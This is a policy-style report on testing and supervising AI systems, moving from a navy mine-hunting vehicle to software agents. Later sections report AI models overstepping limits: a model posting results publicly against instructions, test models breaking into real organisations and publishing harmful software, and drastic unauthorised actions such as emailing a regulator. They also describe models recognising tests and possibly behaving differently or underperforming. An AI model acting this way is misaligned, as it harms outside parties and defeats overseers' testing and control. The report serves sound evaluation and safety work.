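| New type of enemy mine | Detection of copies of that mine | That "no mines found" does not cover the new type until the vehicle passes |

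The Department recommends continued testing after a system enters service, because serious failures may be too rare to appear in even thorough earlier tests. It advises teams to monitor performance, collect users' comments, run realistic exercises and ask "red teams" to try to make the system fail. This testing costs money and can disrupt normal work.

In a simple version for the harbour, the navy would hide two dummy mines on the seabed every month. Over a year, a vehicle that finds 95% of mines would miss about one of the 24, while one that had fallen to 75% would miss about six. The crew should know about the test but not where the mines are. The test would also help prevent complacency, because operators would find out about some of the vehicle's misses.

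### What to tell users

The Department recommends using experience with systems in service to improve training and military doctrine, but says little about what users need to know after an update. A notice that mentions only "improved performance" could do harm, as the example with sand and mud shows. A better notice would read: "The vehicle now makes more mistakes on sand. Send divers to check its labels there. You no longer need to check its labels on mud."

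Operators should also practise with the new version before they depend on it, using cases where the two versions give different answers. A short test could show whether they have changed their habits. If operators still send divers to the mud, the navy could keep using the old version until those operators have had more training.

Frequent updates make this harder, because operators may not have time to learn one version's weaknesses before the next arrives. At the extreme, a system keeps learning in service and may change after every mission. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification becomes less certain when such a weapon meets conditions it was not tested in. An enemy could also deceive its sensors to teach it the wrong lessons. A navy can avoid much of this risk by collecting data at sea but retraining the vehicle ashore,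 where testers can examine the new version before anyone uses it.

But retraining ashore takes time, and an enemy may introduce a new mine that the vehicle cannot recognise. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that the department can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. A plan like the FDA's would help the navy retrain quickly without abandoning its tests. The navy could decide in advance which tests a retrained detector must pass, who will run them and what operators must learn. Engineers could then start retraining the day divers recover a new mine, and nobody would have to negotiate the pass mark while ships waited.

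## Do staged tests work for AI agents that act through software?

Staged tests can catch many faults in AI agents that act through software, but a good result is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in later use than it would be for a vehicle. These agents combine a language model (a neural network that produces text) with a program that lets the model use tools. The agent can run code, search files or send messages, then read the result and choose its next step.

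Suppose the navy uses an agent to maintain the program that plans the harbour vehicle's search lanes. The agent could go through stages much like the vehicle's, starting in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from real systems.

| Stage | Harbour vehicle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed trial | A simulator, then a test basin | A sandbox with a copy of the lane-planning program |
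| Limited release | An empty harbour with dummy mines | A few engineers use the agent and approve each change |
| Wider access | A busy harbour | All the engineers use it, and it makes some changes without asking |

A sandbox can be more realistic than a vehicle's simulator, because it can hold an exact copy of the program, while a simulator only approximates the sea. The simulation-to-reality gap returns when an agent's commands affect physical things. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results in simulated and real smart homes. All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. Checking only each light's final state would have missed them. Such brief failures hardly matter in a lamp but might matter in a lock or a valve.

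### Open-ended tasks and changing models

The harbour vehicle faces billions of combinations of conditions but has only one job, while a general-purpose agent may get any job a user can describe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents customers had built on the company's Claude models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and the rest included customer service, sales and finance. Nobody could write a complete list of operating conditions for such a product, and success at repairing code is poor evidence that an agent can handle a disputed refund.

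*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) suggests that AI systems often do worse in real use than in the laboratory partly because the test scenarios are unrealistic. *AlphaEval* (2026) built tests from companies' actual requirements and found that leading agents did markedly worse on such work. A navy could avoid part of the problem by limiting its agent to the lane-planning program, but it would lose much of the flexibility that makes a general agent attractive.

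The models also change often, and many companies that build products on them struggle to retest after each update. *AlphaEval* surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but it suggests that some companies lacked the criteria to tell whether an agent had passed a stage gate.

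### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve all actions automatically. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
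| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions both increase, whereas complacent users would probably not interrupt more often. The company argues that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action might create work without making anyone safer.

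Approving each action can become a reflex. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports second-hand that users approve 93% of an agent's requests. Users could be approving requests carelessly, or they could be checking them carefully and finding most of them sensible.

Experienced users may interrupt more for reasons unrelated to skill. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each action. Many interruptions have little to do with stopping a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. As in the survey of Tesla drivers, people who distrusted the agent may have dropped out.

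Anthropic's figures are consistent with either complacency or better supervision. To tell which, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users let through. Suppose that 10 of every 100 turns contain a serious mistake. A new user interrupts five turns and stops a mistake each time, so the over-reliance rate is 50%. An experienced user interrupts nine turns, three to stop a mistake and six because the agent is slow. That user lets through seven of the ten mistakes, a rate of 70%. If all nine interruptions had stopped mistakes, the rate would be 10%.

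Data from Anthropic staff is more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the pattern we would expect if people relied on the agent more as it improved. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic employees may be unusually good at supervising their company's agent.

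The company also concludes that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle, which would be under-reliance. It cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that these figures are not directly comparable, since one measures how difficult a task is and the other how long an agent works. An agent that fails half the time may also need close supervision, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people using its agents more.

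Software is unusually easy to supervise because engineers can run it before release to see whether it works. A lawyer checking a contract written by an agent may need as much expertise as someone writing one. Users who approved everything automatically in a field like law would have fewer chances than programmers to notice a mistake, even if they watched as closely.

### When a model recognises the test

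Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. The harbour vehicle can't recognise a test, so it responds to a dummy mine as it would to a live one if both return the same echo. But a language model reads the instructions, files and messages around its task, and any of them may look artificial.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates recognising a test from responding to it by grading a model's text from 0 to 3. A model scores 0 if it gives no sign of awareness, 1 for an ambiguous hint, 2 if it clearly recognises a possible test and 3 if it changes its answer for that reason. Researchers can grade only what the model writes, so they can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

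In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 12 models directly to classify 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. One question was whether a slightly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The researchers scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

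Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it more suspicious, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Their method also cannot detect a model that pretends not to recognise a test. Models' unprompted comments about being tested give a lower limit. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which show that the share of cases in which it made such comments rose from 20% to 80% during training. Training can therefore make a model recognise tests more often, even if its developers do not intend it to.

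Tests are weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use if the agent can recognise them. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows the rule in those. It will break the rule in only 1% of tests (20% × 5%), however many tests the developer runs. If the agent recognised every test, even 3,000 perfect results would rule out nothing about its behaviour in use.

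A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it concludes that nothing there has real consequences. It may also deliberately do poorly in an ability test. A developer who knows only that a model recognised a test therefore cannot correct for this by adding a safety margin, because the result may be too high or too low.

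### Making the tests more realistic

A model might recognise a test because the setting looks fake or because the task is unusual. Souly, Kirk and their colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to separate these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They built an imitation of Claude Code in which another model played the user and produced the results of the agent's actions. On ordinary coding tasks, models could hardly tell records from the imitation apart from records of the institute's real use of Claude Code. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

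Souly and colleagues then gave models opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. The models rated records of these trials as more test-like than real records, even though the imitation setting had not changed. When reasoning before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught.

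They also argue that suspicion does not always spoil a test. If real users sometimes set the same unusual task, a model would probably be suspicious then too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This is a good argument for tasks that occur in real use, but some of the most dangerous opportunities may arise only after a company gives an agent much more freedom, when the agent may have good reason to believe that they are real.

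Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried to make the simulated user and computer more convincing in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a later study with co-authors from the institute and Anthropic. They had the simulating model draft four versions of each message or result. A copy of the model under test criticised each draft, and the simulating model revised it. The copy then picked the version that looked most like real use.

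The researchers measured the improvement by showing the model being tested pairs of records, one from a test and one from real use, and asking it which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time.

| Model | Chose the ordinary test | Chose the improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
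| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method helped with all four models, but even the best result was about halfway to 50%. The same model both criticised the drafts and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect what that model rates as realistic. The more realistic tests also tended to drift away from the behaviour the researchers wanted to examine.

The extra realism changed the results. In the ordinary tests, harmful requests were often blatant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them. When the realistic tests placed the harm inside routine work, it often complied, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5, by contrast, showed less worrying behaviour in the realistic tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that its drastic actions in the ordinary tests, such as emailing a regulator without permission, had mostly followed a contrived set of circumstances that the realistic tests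 did not produce.

### Comparing forecasts with real behaviour

Developers can also build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a conversation between a user and an existing model, remove personal details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measure how often the same kinds occur in real traffic and compare the rates.

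The researchers fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, which makes this a stricter check than the CubeSat team's comparison after its flight. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were right about the direction of change 84% of the time. The new model also showed about as much evaluation awareness in these tests as in real use, and far less than in traditional tests.

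The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method was more useful when behaviour changed substantially, which is when developers most need a warning.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the rebuilt environment and the real one. Rebuilding a conversation is fairly easy, but an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and programs that have since changed. The main study used ordinary ChatGPT conversations and excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it is better evidence about chatbots than about agents. A single new reply, like a test on recorded sonar, also cannot show where a long series of actions would lead, although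 in early trials the researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating several replies.

### OpenAI's pause and limited return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored its use. Over long series of actions, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before release had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to continue.

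In one case, a user told the model to share its results only inside the company, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but outsiders had already seen the results and used them in their own work. Access to the model was restricted, but its actions could still affect people outside the company. A safety launch can keep a harbour vehicle away from ferries, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a result once people have read it.

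OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. Its earlier safeguards had judged actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that no user would approve. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole series and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. This is a form of runtime assurance, but the monitor has to judge what the agent is trying to do, which is harder to check than a rover's tilt.

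Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI notes that it could not recreate the situations exactly. Engineers who design safeguards around known incidents also need to test them on new ones.

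On 20 July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation with a flat prior, several weeks without a failure would give only an even chance of going the same length of time again without one. The limited release worked in that it exposed faults while few people were using the model. That is OpenAI's own assessment, and it omits how many incidents occurred and how much work the model did without one.

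### When the simulation was connected to the internet

The day after OpenAI published that account, it disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review records of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

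Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. The models had to break into an invented target and find a hidden piece of information, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But a single run can do a lot of damage, and in one of the six, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

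The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real but continued. Another considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped once it realised, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

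Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It says the safeguards on its public models, which it had left off for these tests, would have blocked the attacks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes its account to the company's post, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's judgement. When Anthropic published the post, it was discussing a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

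A vehicle simulator normally isn't connected to a real vehicle, so a mistake in it can't cause a real accident. An AI agent, however, may use the same commands in a sandbox as on the internet, and only the sandbox's boundary stops those commands from affecting real systems. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but the company didn't find any of them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

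Efforts to prevent evaluation awareness can make such a mistake more dangerous. Testers want simulations to look real, but an agent used to realistic simulations may mistake a real system for a simulation. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. It also thinks checking the connections beforehand and watching the runs live could have exposed the fault sooner. Before testing its lane-planning agent, the navy could ask someone outside the team to try to reach a real network from inside the sandbox, and postpone the test if that person succeeds.
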